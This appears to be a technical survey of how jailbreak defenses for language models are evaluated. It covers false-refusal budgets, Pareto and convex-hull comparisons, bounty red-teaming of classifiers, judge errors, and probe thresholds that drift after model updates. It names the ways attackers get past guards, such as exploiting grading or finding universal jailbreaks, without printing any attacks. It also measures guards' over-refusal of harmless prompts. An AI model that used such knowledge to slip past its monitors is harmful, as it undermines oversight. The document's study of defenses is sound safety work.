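An operator can limit a defense's false refusals by applying it only to suspicious requests. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied ECSO, a defense that does little unless the input contains an image. Attaching an unrelated image to every prompt made ECSO far more effective but also made models refuse many more harmless requests. The researchers therefore tried attaching the image only when a small detector flagged the prompt as encoded. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

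| Image attached to | Harmless prompts refused | ASR, code family | ASR, logic family |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 11% | 89% | 49% |
| Every prompt | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Prompts the detector flags | 11% | 10% | 42% |

A random mixture that refused only 11% of harmless prompts would almost never attach the image, so its ASRs would stay at 89% and 49%. The detector does far better on the first family of attacks, catching nearly all of them, but it caught only 12–16% of the second. Its false-positive rate was at most 1%, but all the harmless prompts in this test were plain text, and harmless prompts that contain code might trigger it much more often.

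### The convex hull

Random mixing extends to any number of systems. If each system is a point on a plot of its two error rates, the mixtures of two systems lie on the straight line between their points. The best rates a mixture can reach lie on the edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, used this hull to compare classifiers when nobody knows the costs of errors precisely. A classifier that outputs scores appears on the plot as an ROC curve, and one that outputs only yes or no appears as a single point. They show that a classifier can have the lowest expected cost, for some combination of error costs and attack frequency, only if it lies on the upper-left edge of the hull. An evaluator can discard the others, and a new classifier matters only if it extends the hull.

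The slope rule that sets a guard's threshold from expected costs also picks the best point on the hull.

Being on the hull is a stricter requirement than being Pareto-optimal. In the earlier example, a third system with a false-refusal rate of 5% and an ASR of 50% would be Pareto-optimal, because the undefended model has a higher ASR and the defended one has a higher false-refusal rate. It would not be on the hull, because the mixture has an ASR of 45% at the same false-refusal rate.

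An operator who can accept a 5% false-refusal rate should still deploy the third system, since attackers could defeat the mixture by retrying. A researcher, however, would have a weaker case for presenting the third system as an advance.

### Testing a claim of Pareto-optimality

Park and colleagues propose ASGuard, a defense that identifies which parts of a model one family of attacks exploits. It dampens those parts while fine-tuning the model to refuse, then removes the dampening. In their abstract, they describe the result as a Pareto-optimal balance between safety and utility.

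On the two error rates, the claim is true for all four models, but it is weak, since nine of the ten systems compared on Llama are Pareto-optimal. The hull gives a harder test. The last column of the next table shows the lowest ASR that a random mixture of the other systems could reach at ASGuard's false-refusal rate, where the mixture may include a system that refuses everything.

| Model | ASGuard's false-refusal rate | ASGuard's ASR | Best mixture's ASR |
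|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 8% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.0% | 19% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.2% | 9% | 10% |

On three models, ASGuard beats the mixture by only one or two percentage points, which would be one or two attacks in a hundred. On Gemma, it does much worse than the mixture. The 5/95 fine-tuned version stopped every attack there and refused 89.0% of the harmless prompts, so ASGuard is Pareto-optimal on Gemma only because it refuses one percentage point fewer of those prompts.

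However, those two rates don't measure the loss of general knowledge. The 5/95 version of Gemma scored 43% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72% for ASGuard, and the mixture would have most of that loss. A mixture based on the 30/70 version, which kept more of its knowledge, would score about 67% on MMLU, a moderate loss, and have an ASR of 9%, still much lower than ASGuard's.

The choice of benign prompts can also make the mixtures look better than they would in use. On Qwen, a mixture that refuses two-thirds of all requests at random and passes the rest to another of the defenses could nearly equal ASGuard. The two would refuse equally often on OR-Bench's hard prompts. On ordinary traffic, however, the mixture would still refuse at least two-thirds of requests, while ASGuard would presumably refuse far fewer. Comparing a defense with a mixture is therefore fair only when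 the benign prompts resemble the operator's own traffic.

### What a Pareto set leaves open

A Pareto set depends on which defenses were tested. Adding one defense can remove several others from the set, so a mediocre defense may be included only because a stronger one wasn't tested.

Chance also puts systems in the set. Suppose an evaluator tests 16 systems that are all equally good, so that their measured rates differ only through independent sampling errors. The expected number of Pareto-optimal systems is

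1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 ≈ 3.4.

Three or four of the 16 would seem to offer the best trade-offs, even though none is better than the rest. Measuring the apparent winners again on new prompts shows which ones keep their advantage.

The Pareto-optimal set also doesn't determine which defense to choose. In its summary, *Decoy Images* calls ECSO the only Pareto-optimal defense for the Gemini and GPT models. On GPT-4o-mini with the unrelated image attached, ECSO refused 14% of harmless prompts and had an ASR of 4% on the code family. SAGE, a prompt-based defense, refused 88% and had an ASR of zero. Yet both are Pareto-optimal by the usual definition. Nearly every operator would prefer ECSO, but that preference comes from their limit on false refusals.

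### Counting a behavior as broken if any attack works

*Blind, Not Weak* is the most thorough of these studies, and its measure of attack success needs explaining first. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviors, from the HarmBench benchmark and put each one through eleven attacks. They count a behavior as broken if at least one attack obtains harmful help:

best-of-suite ASR = (1/|B|) Σ max s(a, b), summed over behaviors b in B,

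where s(a, b) is 1 if attack a succeeds on behavior b and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over the attacks.

They chose this measure because a real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. Suppose each of eleven attacks succeeds on 10% of behaviors. If all of them break the same behaviors, the attacker gets help with 10%. If their successes are independent, the attacker gets help with 69%. The average ASR is 10% in both cases. With a guard alone on the Qwen model, average ASRs were 17–20%, but at least one attack succeeded on 66–84% of behaviors.

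The two measures can give opposite answers about whether a change helps. When the researchers doubled SemanticSmooth's copies, eight of the eleven attacks became weaker, but the share of behaviors broken rose from 81% to 83%. That rise is well within chance, which suggests that the extra copies didn't help against an attacker who can choose among methods.

Best-of-suite ASR depends heavily on the suite. Adding an attack can raise it but never lower it, so results from different suites aren't comparable, and a conclusion can depend on a single attack. After correction for multiple tests, adding the plain-language preprocessor to a guard produced no statistically reliable improvement in any of the ten guard-model pairs on the full suite, but it did in nine of them when one particular attack was excluded.

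The measure also assumes that the attacker can make eleven attempts. An operator who closes accounts after a few flags may find the average ASR more relevant, so both are worth reporting.

### Sixteen configurations of five guards

Zhang and colleagues tested five guards around two open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They ran each guard alone, with the preprocessor, and with the preprocessor plus a second check in which the guard also reads the text before restatement. Including the undefended baseline, that makes 16 configurations per model. They measured false refusals on 300 OR-Bench hard prompts, each presented once as text and once as an image.

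Four of the 16 configurations were Pareto-optimal on each model. The table lists the four for Qwen.

| Configuration | False-refusal rate | Behaviors broken |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 25.8% | 89% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 29.0% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3, preprocessor and second check | 35.5% | 49% |
| WildGuard, preprocessor and second check | 83.3% | 43% |

With false refusals capped at 40%, the best configuration lets attackers break 49% of behaviors. Lowering the cap to 35% raises that to 66%, while raising it to 80% brings no improvement. The researchers describe this as a cliff followed by a plateau. Because of the plateau, an operator choosing among these systems would gain no safety by raising the cap from 36% to anything below 83%.

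The cliff's position is less certain than its existence, because it depends on one configuration that refused 35.5% of harmless prompts, half a percentage point over the 35% limit. On an earlier sample of harmless prompts, the same configuration refused about 33%, and the cliff fell between the 35% and 30% limits.

The last row of the table could also change from run to run. Over three runs, the attacks succeeded on 43%, 46% and 51% of behaviors against WildGuard's configuration, and on 50%, 45% and 45% against the corresponding Qwen3Guard configuration. Qwen3Guard's false-refusal rate was slightly lower (83.2% versus 83.3%), so WildGuard would have dropped out of the Pareto set in the second and third runs. The attacks succeeded on 49% of behaviors against Llama Guard 3's configuration in every run.

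The researchers also improved on the grid's results with a configuration outside it, which combined WildGuard's configuration with SemanticSmooth. Attackers broke 30% of behaviors at a false-refusal rate of about 84%. Each defense stops some attacks that the other misses. This was an exploratory test on one guard and one model, but it shows that results beyond the four Pareto-optimal points are possible.

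When random mixing is compared with a guard on best-of-suite ASR, random refusal should be decided separately for each of the eleven attempts per behavior, because the guard faces all eleven. Suppose the undefended Qwen model refused 77% of all requests at random, which would give it the same false-refusal rate as WildGuard, 83.3%. If refusal were decided only once per behavior, attackers would break only 20% of behaviors, and WildGuard would look worse than random refusal. If it were decided for each attempt, a behavior that three of the attacks can break would be broken 53% of the time instead of 23%.

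### Could better thresholds have filled the gap?

The researchers ran each guard at its default setting, so the gap between 36% and 83% might only reflect poorly chosen thresholds. In the supplement, they tested this for the guards used alone on Qwen. They took each guard's score from the probabilities it gave to its verdict words and tried every threshold. They needed no new answers from the model, because an attack succeeds when the guard lets it through and the undefended model's answer is harmful, and they had already judged whether those answers were harmful.

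The sweep used the earlier benign sample, of which the undefended model refused 26%. The table gives the lowest share of behaviors broken within each false-refusal budget.

| Guard | Default setting | Budget 35% | Budget 50% | Budget 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| ThinkGuard | 77% | 89% | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 89% | 68% | 57% |
| WildGuard | 76% | 89% | 74% | 70% |
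| GuardReasoner-VL | 85% | 89% | 88% | 88% |

For four of the five guards, the only threshold that met a 35% false-refusal budget blocked nothing, which left 89% of behaviors broken, the same as with no defense. Only Llama Guard 3 had a poorly chosen default threshold. Changing it cut the share of behaviors broken from 68% to 57% and raised the false-refusal rate by two percentage points.

The default settings alone would have given a misleading ranking for a 35% budget. Four guards exceeded that budget at their default settings, even though their results there, between 75% and 85%, look like moderate protection. The sweep does not show whether moving the thresholds would help the configurations with the preprocessor, where the guard reads different text.

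### The floor under every budget

Without a guard, Qwen refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts, so a guard could add only nine percentage points of refusals under a 35% false-refusal budget. InternVL3 refused 59.8%, and no configuration built on it met a budget below 50%, however good the guard. Both models would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary traffic than of these hard prompts.

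Zhang and colleagues therefore report both the total false-refusal rate and the increase over the undefended model. With the preprocessor and second check, WildGuard's total was 83.3% on Qwen and 89.2% on InternVL3, while its increases were 57.5 and 29.3 percentage points. The guard looks slightly worse on InternVL3 when judged by the total, but much better when judged by the increase, which is about half as large as on Qwen.

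With the preprocessor alone, on the earlier benign sample, WildGuard blocked 54.0% of the harmless prompts on Qwen and 71.5% on InternVL3, but more of the prompts it blocked on InternVL3 were ones the model itself also refused. The smaller increase on InternVL3 therefore does not mean that the guard made fewer mistakes there.

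## What have comparisons at matched budgets found?

Tehabsim and colleagues hold every guard to the same false-refusal budget, as does the threshold sweep in *Blind, Not Weak*. Few other comparisons are matched as closely. Some adjust one defense to match and leave its rivals at their original settings, and others equalize refusals while the attackers' effort or the guarded model differs.

### A retrained guard at its old refusal rate

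In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a developer could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. They gave each of five defenses between 1 and 25 successful prompts from each of six attack families. The defenses learned from a language model's imitations of those prompts and from harmless WildChat prompts. The best defense was a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2. With one example per family, it cut ASR by 99.6% on new prompts from the same families and by 93.6% on altered versions of the attacks, averaged over three guarded models.

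Fine-tuning a guard on thousands of attacks may make it flag more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones. Peng and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after fine-tuning so that the system refused the same share of harmless prompts as before. The attack success rate was still much lower, which supports their conclusion that the guard had become better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

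The false-refusal rates were not matched exactly. Peng and colleagues set the threshold on the training prompts, and refusals rose slightly on the test prompts, as one would expect when a guard has already been trained to treat the first set as harmless. They also took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, and they acknowledge that part of the result probably comes from the guard adapting to that dataset. On another service's traffic, the retrained guard might have refused more often than the original.

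The researchers did not adjust the refusal rates of the other four defenses. The fine-tuned guard still ranks first at the settings tested, because it had the lowest ASR and the smallest rise in refusals. The order of the other four is less clear. One of them, which blocked prompts matching certain text patterns, cut ASR more than fifteenfold on familiar attacks after one example per family, but all four raised refusals by different amounts. Two of the four produced scores, so an evaluator could have matched their refusal rates as well.

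Resetting the threshold also makes it fair to compare versions of the fine-tuned guard with each other. The version trained only on the observed examples had an average ASR of about 12% across familiar and altered attacks. With 1,000 attempted imitations per family, the average fell to about 1.3%.

### Red teaming two designs at 0.1%

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a new "exchange classifier", which reads a response together with its prompt, is harder to get past than the older design, which uses separate classifiers for prompts and responses. A response that looks harmless on its own can look clearly harmful when read with its prompt. They set the thresholds so that both designs had a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Red teamers working for bounties then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk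 vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

The red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is a little under half the first, but the counts are so small that chance could easily explain the gap. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two designs were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own, and the probability of two or fewer would be

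Σ C(15, i) × 0.245ⁱ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.25, summed over i from 0 to 2.

A result at least this favourable to the new design would therefore occur about one time in four even if the design made no difference. The 95% interval for the new design's vulnerability rate runs from about a twentieth of the old rate to about twice that rate. The calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one person found a trick and submitted several variations.

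The researchers would have needed roughly 1.7 million queries against each design for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The designs look more alike if we count only the worst attacks. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard, or 0.006 per thousand queries, compared with one attack on the exchange classifier, or 0.004 per thousand.

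Cunningham and colleagues then used exchange classifiers to build two cascades that need less compute. One uses a small classifier as its first stage, and the other, which is the production system, uses a linear probe.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in production | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
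| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. This is some evidence that exchange classifiers are harder to get past. But the campaigns against the last two systems used four new questions and a different bounty scheme. Participants also no longer paid for queries out of a limited credit, so they had less reason to use them sparingly. That could lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the guard was no better. Other changes, such as giving participants sample questions with the grading rubrics, could have had the opposite effect.

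Although both designs' thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the exchange classifier refused only about half as much production traffic as the older design, which refused 0.073%. This mismatch doesn't undermine the claim that the exchange classifier is better, because lowering its threshold until it also refused 0.073% would have caught at least as many attacks as it did at the original threshold. The evidence that it refuses less is stronger than the evidence that it has fewer vulnerabilities, because it presumably rests on far more data, though the production rates come from different weeks and different guarded models.

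The same reasoning does not show that the production system is better than the two-stage one, which had more vulnerabilities per query but refused less traffic. The difference in vulnerabilities could also be due to chance, because if the two were equally robust, the production system would still have had one vulnerability or none about half the time. Its clear advantage is that it costs an eighth as much to run.

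Cunningham and colleagues also compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop must come from something other than the newer design, such as different thresholds or different traffic sampling.

### Replaying the same attacks

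Red teaming gives each system different attacks, so Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with ordinary classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red teaming. They excluded exchanges from anyone whose attempts had been used in training, and set every defense to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

A linear probe that read all of the guarded model's layers had an ASR of about 1.4%. This was lower than a small text classifier's ASR and almost as low as that of a text classifier about three times larger, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the probe's output with the larger classifier's worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, which costs more to run, probably because the probe makes different mistakes. The probe's scores on the attacks correlated less with the larger classifier's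 scores than the small classifier's scores did.

The researchers varied the probe's design while holding its refusal rate on WildChat at 0.1%. ASR rose when they removed the averaging over neighbouring tokens, stopped giving extra weight during training to the tokens that looked most harmful, or had the probe read fewer layers. Because the refusal rate was fixed, differences in strictness on that traffic don't explain these increases.

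These thresholds gave the guards equal false-refusal rates on general conversation, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A developer with a separate limit on false refusals for scientific users might have to raise the probe's threshold, and the probe would then catch fewer attacks. If the gap on scientific requests is large, the probe might no longer perform nearly as well as the larger classifier.

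The stored attacks may also favour the probe, because people probably wrote many of them while trying to get past text classifiers.

The 1.4% may also be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. Sharma and colleagues checked for this problem in the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers and found that the output classifier intervened too late in 1.17% of attempts. If the probe were equally slow, its true ASR would be nearly double the reported figure.

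### What improves a guard at a fixed false-positive rate

In the 2025 work, Sharma and colleagues trained many classifiers and compared their TPRs under fixed false-positive limits. They varied the size of the classifier, the amount of training data and the number of ways they transformed the training examples, such as by translating or paraphrasing them. TPR generally rose with all three. Most published descriptions of bigger or better-trained guards don't make clear whether those guards are also stricter. The fixed limits largely rule out that explanation for this family of guards. The comparison doesn't hold computation fixed, since a larger classifier uses more of it for every message.

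Adding examples of permitted content, such as cooking chemistry and fireworks, to the guard's training data improved robustness by over 40%. The guard then gave harmless prompts lower scores, so the researchers could lower the threshold and catch more attacks without exceeding the false-positive limit.

They also ran the reverse comparison, holding robustness fixed and measuring false positives on chemistry questions. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions. The fixed level of robustness was well below what the finished system reached, so the trend may not hold at the thresholds a developer would deploy. The finished classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for specialists.

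A developer without the means to train a classifier can instead prompt a large model to act as one, using instructions and examples. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More examples raised its detection rate at a fixed false-positive limit, but it still did worse than a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their main test, the fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks and added fewer refusals than every prompted version, so they rank higher even without matching false-refusal rates.

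In these curves, the classifiers that screen responses did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, but this does not show that they generalize exceptionally well. The researchers held out ways of altering prompts, and these classifiers do not take prompts as input. The held-out attacks also tended to make the model write worse answers, which probably looked more suspicious.

### Five guards after calibration

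Punjabi measured how five widely used guards (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) perform when a stricter calibration replaces their default thresholds. The benign data was built from 150 hard prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset, along with paraphrases of those prompts. At the default thresholds, the guards flagged between 5% and 92% of the benign paraphrases.

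Punjabi then gave each prompt its own threshold, based on how the guard scored paraphrases of it.

| | Default threshold | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged | 5–92% | 11–23% |
| JailbreakBench attacks detected | 36–100% | 10–42% |

After calibration, four of the five guards detected 10–14% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They flagged harmless prompts about as often or more often, so they did no better than flagging prompts at random. Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the attacks. The highest false-positive rate among the five guards was 23%, so Llama Guard 4 did better than chance even if that rate was its own.

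The result shows that much of a guard's high detection rate at its default settings can come from flagging nearly anything that sounds dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how the guards would perform in ordinary use, because the benign prompts were designed to resemble attacks and the guards' false-positive rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points after calibration.

The method may also lower the measured detection rate. If an attack's threshold is set using paraphrases of that attack, which are just as harmful, a guard that recognizes all of them will score them all highly, and the original will not stand out. The guard's detection rate could then be near the floor because the guard is consistent. Punjabi instead treats a rate near the floor as a sign that the guard has not learned to ignore wording. Setting one threshold per guard on the same benign prompts would help distinguish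 the two explanations.

### Thresholds chosen by cost at Google

Google DeepMind instead weighted different kinds of error when setting thresholds for probes that detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions.

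This is another form of the expected-cost rule. Raising the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts by one percentage point counts as much as missing another ten percentage points of attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, those weights would make a missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false refusals. The developers gave security questions a low weight, so they accepted many more errors on them, and the probes flagged 5% to 17% of the short ones.

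Each method therefore gets a threshold suited to the same error weights, but the methods have different false-positive rates. The table shows five of the sixteen classifiers. "Test error" is the weighted sum on the test data, which includes other sets besides these.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
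| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system | 0.1% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe scored by its highest tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 21.9% |

The last probe misses the fewest jailbreaks but flags nearly half of all ordinary long prompts. The selected probe misses far fewer known jailbreaks than the linear probe and flags fewer ordinary short prompts, so it is clearly better on short inputs. The selected probe is harder to compare with the AlphaEvolve probe. Its miss rate is about 9 percentage points lower, but it flags seven times as many ordinary short prompts, and a different threshold on either probe might remove the gap. Kramár and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall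 error between the two.

The long prompts, which average more than 900,000 tokens, did not appear in the validation data. The sixteen classifiers' false-positive rates on these prompts ranged from 0% to 82%. Even if the researchers had matched every probe at, for example, 0.5% on short prompts, the rates on long ones would still have varied widely.

A developer that knows its own costs can sensibly choose a guard by minimising cost. The table is less useful to an outside reader with a 0.1% limit, because most of the classifiers exceed that limit and the table doesn't show how they would perform at a higher threshold.

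### Equal attacks or equal effort

To equalize the attacks, evaluators can replay the same prompts against every guard or have people attack each one, and the two methods can produce different results. Replay favors any guard that the original attackers had not seen. Live attackers can adapt to every guard, but evaluators then have to ensure that they try equally hard against each.

Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries, which corrects for the size of a campaign only if attackers find vulnerabilities at a steady rate. They probably don't, since the one attack that got answers to all eight questions from the system guarded by the exchange classifier took a self-reported 100 hours to develop. If attackers need tens of hours to find anything that works, a short campaign will find fewer vulnerabilities per query than a long one against the same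 defense. The exchange classifier's campaign had a third as many queries as the older design's.

The query count also depends on the guard. The researchers counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. A guard that refuses more queries will put more participants above 5%, which raises the query count and so lowers the vulnerability rate.

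Attackers' skill matters as well as the time they spend. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards. Expert red teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A comparison made with ordinary participants may therefore not hold against experts, even if the participants spent the same number of hours attacking each guard.

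Comparisons should also use the same guarded model, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had little effect because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The replayed bounty prompts from the 2025 work support this: the classifiers lowered the attack success rate far more than safety training did.

But models also differ in how useful their answers remain under attack. Two methods of disguising a request cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA's hardest questions from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. A weaker model might lose more accuracy, and fewer of its answers would contain enough detail to count as successful jailbreaks. If so, the exchange classifier had the harder test, because it protected the stronger model.

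### Errors by the judge

Even when budgets, attacks and models are equal, the results of a comparison depend on who judges whether an answer is harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Harmful responses recognized | "Harmful" verdicts that are correct | ASR it would report |
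|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with instructions | 6% | 89% | 3% |

One paper could report an ASR of 53% and another an ASR of 3% for the same responses. The three general-purpose judges are small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may do much better.

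Using one judge for every defense, as a matched comparison requires, doesn't remove the problem. Write a for the true ASR, r for the share of harmful responses that the judge recognizes and f for the share of harmless responses that it wrongly calls harmful. Then

measured ASR = r × a + f × (1 − a).

If r and f are the same for every defense, the judge keeps the defenses in the right order but shrinks the differences between them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its judging system misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, true ASRs of 10% and 5% would be measured as 42.5% and 40.2%. An evaluator would need about 7,300 attacks per defense to detect that difference reliably, compared with about 430 with a perfect judge.

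Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. For the HarmBench classifier, this turns 53% into 44%, close to the human figure. It works much less well for a strong defense, because precision falls when real successes are rare. If the true ASR were 5% and the classifier kept the same r and f, it would report 20%, and Gao's correction would lower that only to 17%. Solving the equation for a gives

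a = (measured ASR − f) / (r − f),

which recovers the 5%. The evaluator has to estimate r and f on responses like those in the test, since a judge probably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on borderline answers.

The order of the defenses can change when r or f depends on the defense. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of responses that the judges had correctly called harmful, leaving the rest unchanged. The three general-purpose judges then changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, and the HarmBench classifier in 0.4%. Some defenses have a similar effect. A system prompt may lead the model to apologize before giving the harmful answer, while a guard that only blocks never alters the wording. If each defense really let 20% of attacks succeed, the measured success rate with Phi-3.5-mini as the judge would be about 13% for the guard, leaving aside the judge's false alarms,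 and as little as 8% for the system prompt.

Attackers can also exploit the judge if its scores determine their reward. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in their bounty program mostly exploited the grading. Some participants earned points for general technical detail by obtaining very long answers, and others rephrased the question until it was nearly harmless.

Judge errors also accumulate with the number of attempts, because evaluators usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, an attacker who receives 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of an apparent success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that correcting for judge precision considerably lowers the ASR of several attacks, and that a single flagged response is weak evidence of a real success when an attack samples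 many responses. A guard that blocks most attempts leaves the judge fewer responses to flag wrongly, so this error makes a permissive guard look worse than it is.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. When two strong guards have similar ASRs, people can also read every apparent success. At an ASR of 1.4%, 7,000 attacks produce about 100 of these. To find harm that the judge missed, reviewers would also have to sample the responses it passed.

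## Does a threshold keep its false-refusal rate after deployment?

A matched comparison applies to the guards, model and traffic as they were on the day of the test, and three later changes can invalidate it. The developer may update the guarded model, which changes an activation probe's inputs. Users may start sending different kinds of harmless requests. Attackers may also learn what each guard misses, which changes how many attacks it catches but not its false-positive rate (FPR).

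### When the guarded model changes

When a developer replaces a model with a new version, the same prompt produces different activations, so a probe gives it a different score. If the scores of harmless prompts rise and the threshold stays the same, the probe flags more of them.

AUROC depends only on how attacks rank against harmless prompts, so this kind of change does not affect it. Suppose an update changes all of the strong guard's scores from the worked example in the same way, while its threshold stays fixed at 2.33.

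| Effect of the update on every score | AUROC | FPR | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Adds 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Adds 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.24% | 57% |
| Multiplies by 1.2 | 0.983 | 2.6% | 86% |

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how much real model updates change the FPR. They trained linear probes on harmful and benign prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate benign set, and froze both the probe and the threshold. They then replaced the model with its successor and measured the FPR on other benign prompts from the same dataset. They tested 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used two datasets for two of the updates, which makes 18 test cells.

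Most updates in the first phase replaced a base model, which only continues text, with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The FPR at least doubled in eight of that phase's nine cells. The second phase also had nine cells, nearly all of them updates to models that already followed instructions. The FPR at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The table shows six of the 18 cells.

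| Update | FPR after ÷ before | Attacks caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
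| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-refusal rate rose most on the first Mistral update, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is larger than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells.

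The first Mistral update mostly made the probe stricter, but a developer who tracked only detection would think it had doubled the probe's detection rate. The change in the last row is more dangerous because the probe caught half as many attacks, while users would see fewer refusals and have no reason to complain.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, had already tested probes across updates. Fine-tuning often made the probes unreliable, while quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, mostly did not. By Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, none of the probes in the 18 cells needed attention.

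The false-refusal rate on hard benign prompts can also change much more than the overall rate. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's FPR was 1.2 times as high as before on the main benign set and about 2.2 times as high on XSTest's safe prompts.

### Why the two phases are hard to compare

Turning a base model into a chat model may disturb a probe more than later updates do. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper from October 2026 that also found smaller shifts when the model had already been through this kind of training.

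But their two phases differ in more than the kind of update. In the first phase, they gave every model the bare prompt text, even instruct models, which normally receive it in a chat format. In the second phase, they used the chat format for the instruct models and averaged the model's internal numbers over the user's message only. Most of the first phase also used a different dataset. Only the second phase had a selection rule that the researchers fixed before seeing its results.

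Both second-phase updates that doubled the FPR changed the text around the prompt as well as the model. When the researchers read the model's numbers at the end of the formatted prompt instead, neither rate doubled, and one fell by at least half. An operator can't predict from these results which updates will raise or lower the FPR at a given threshold.

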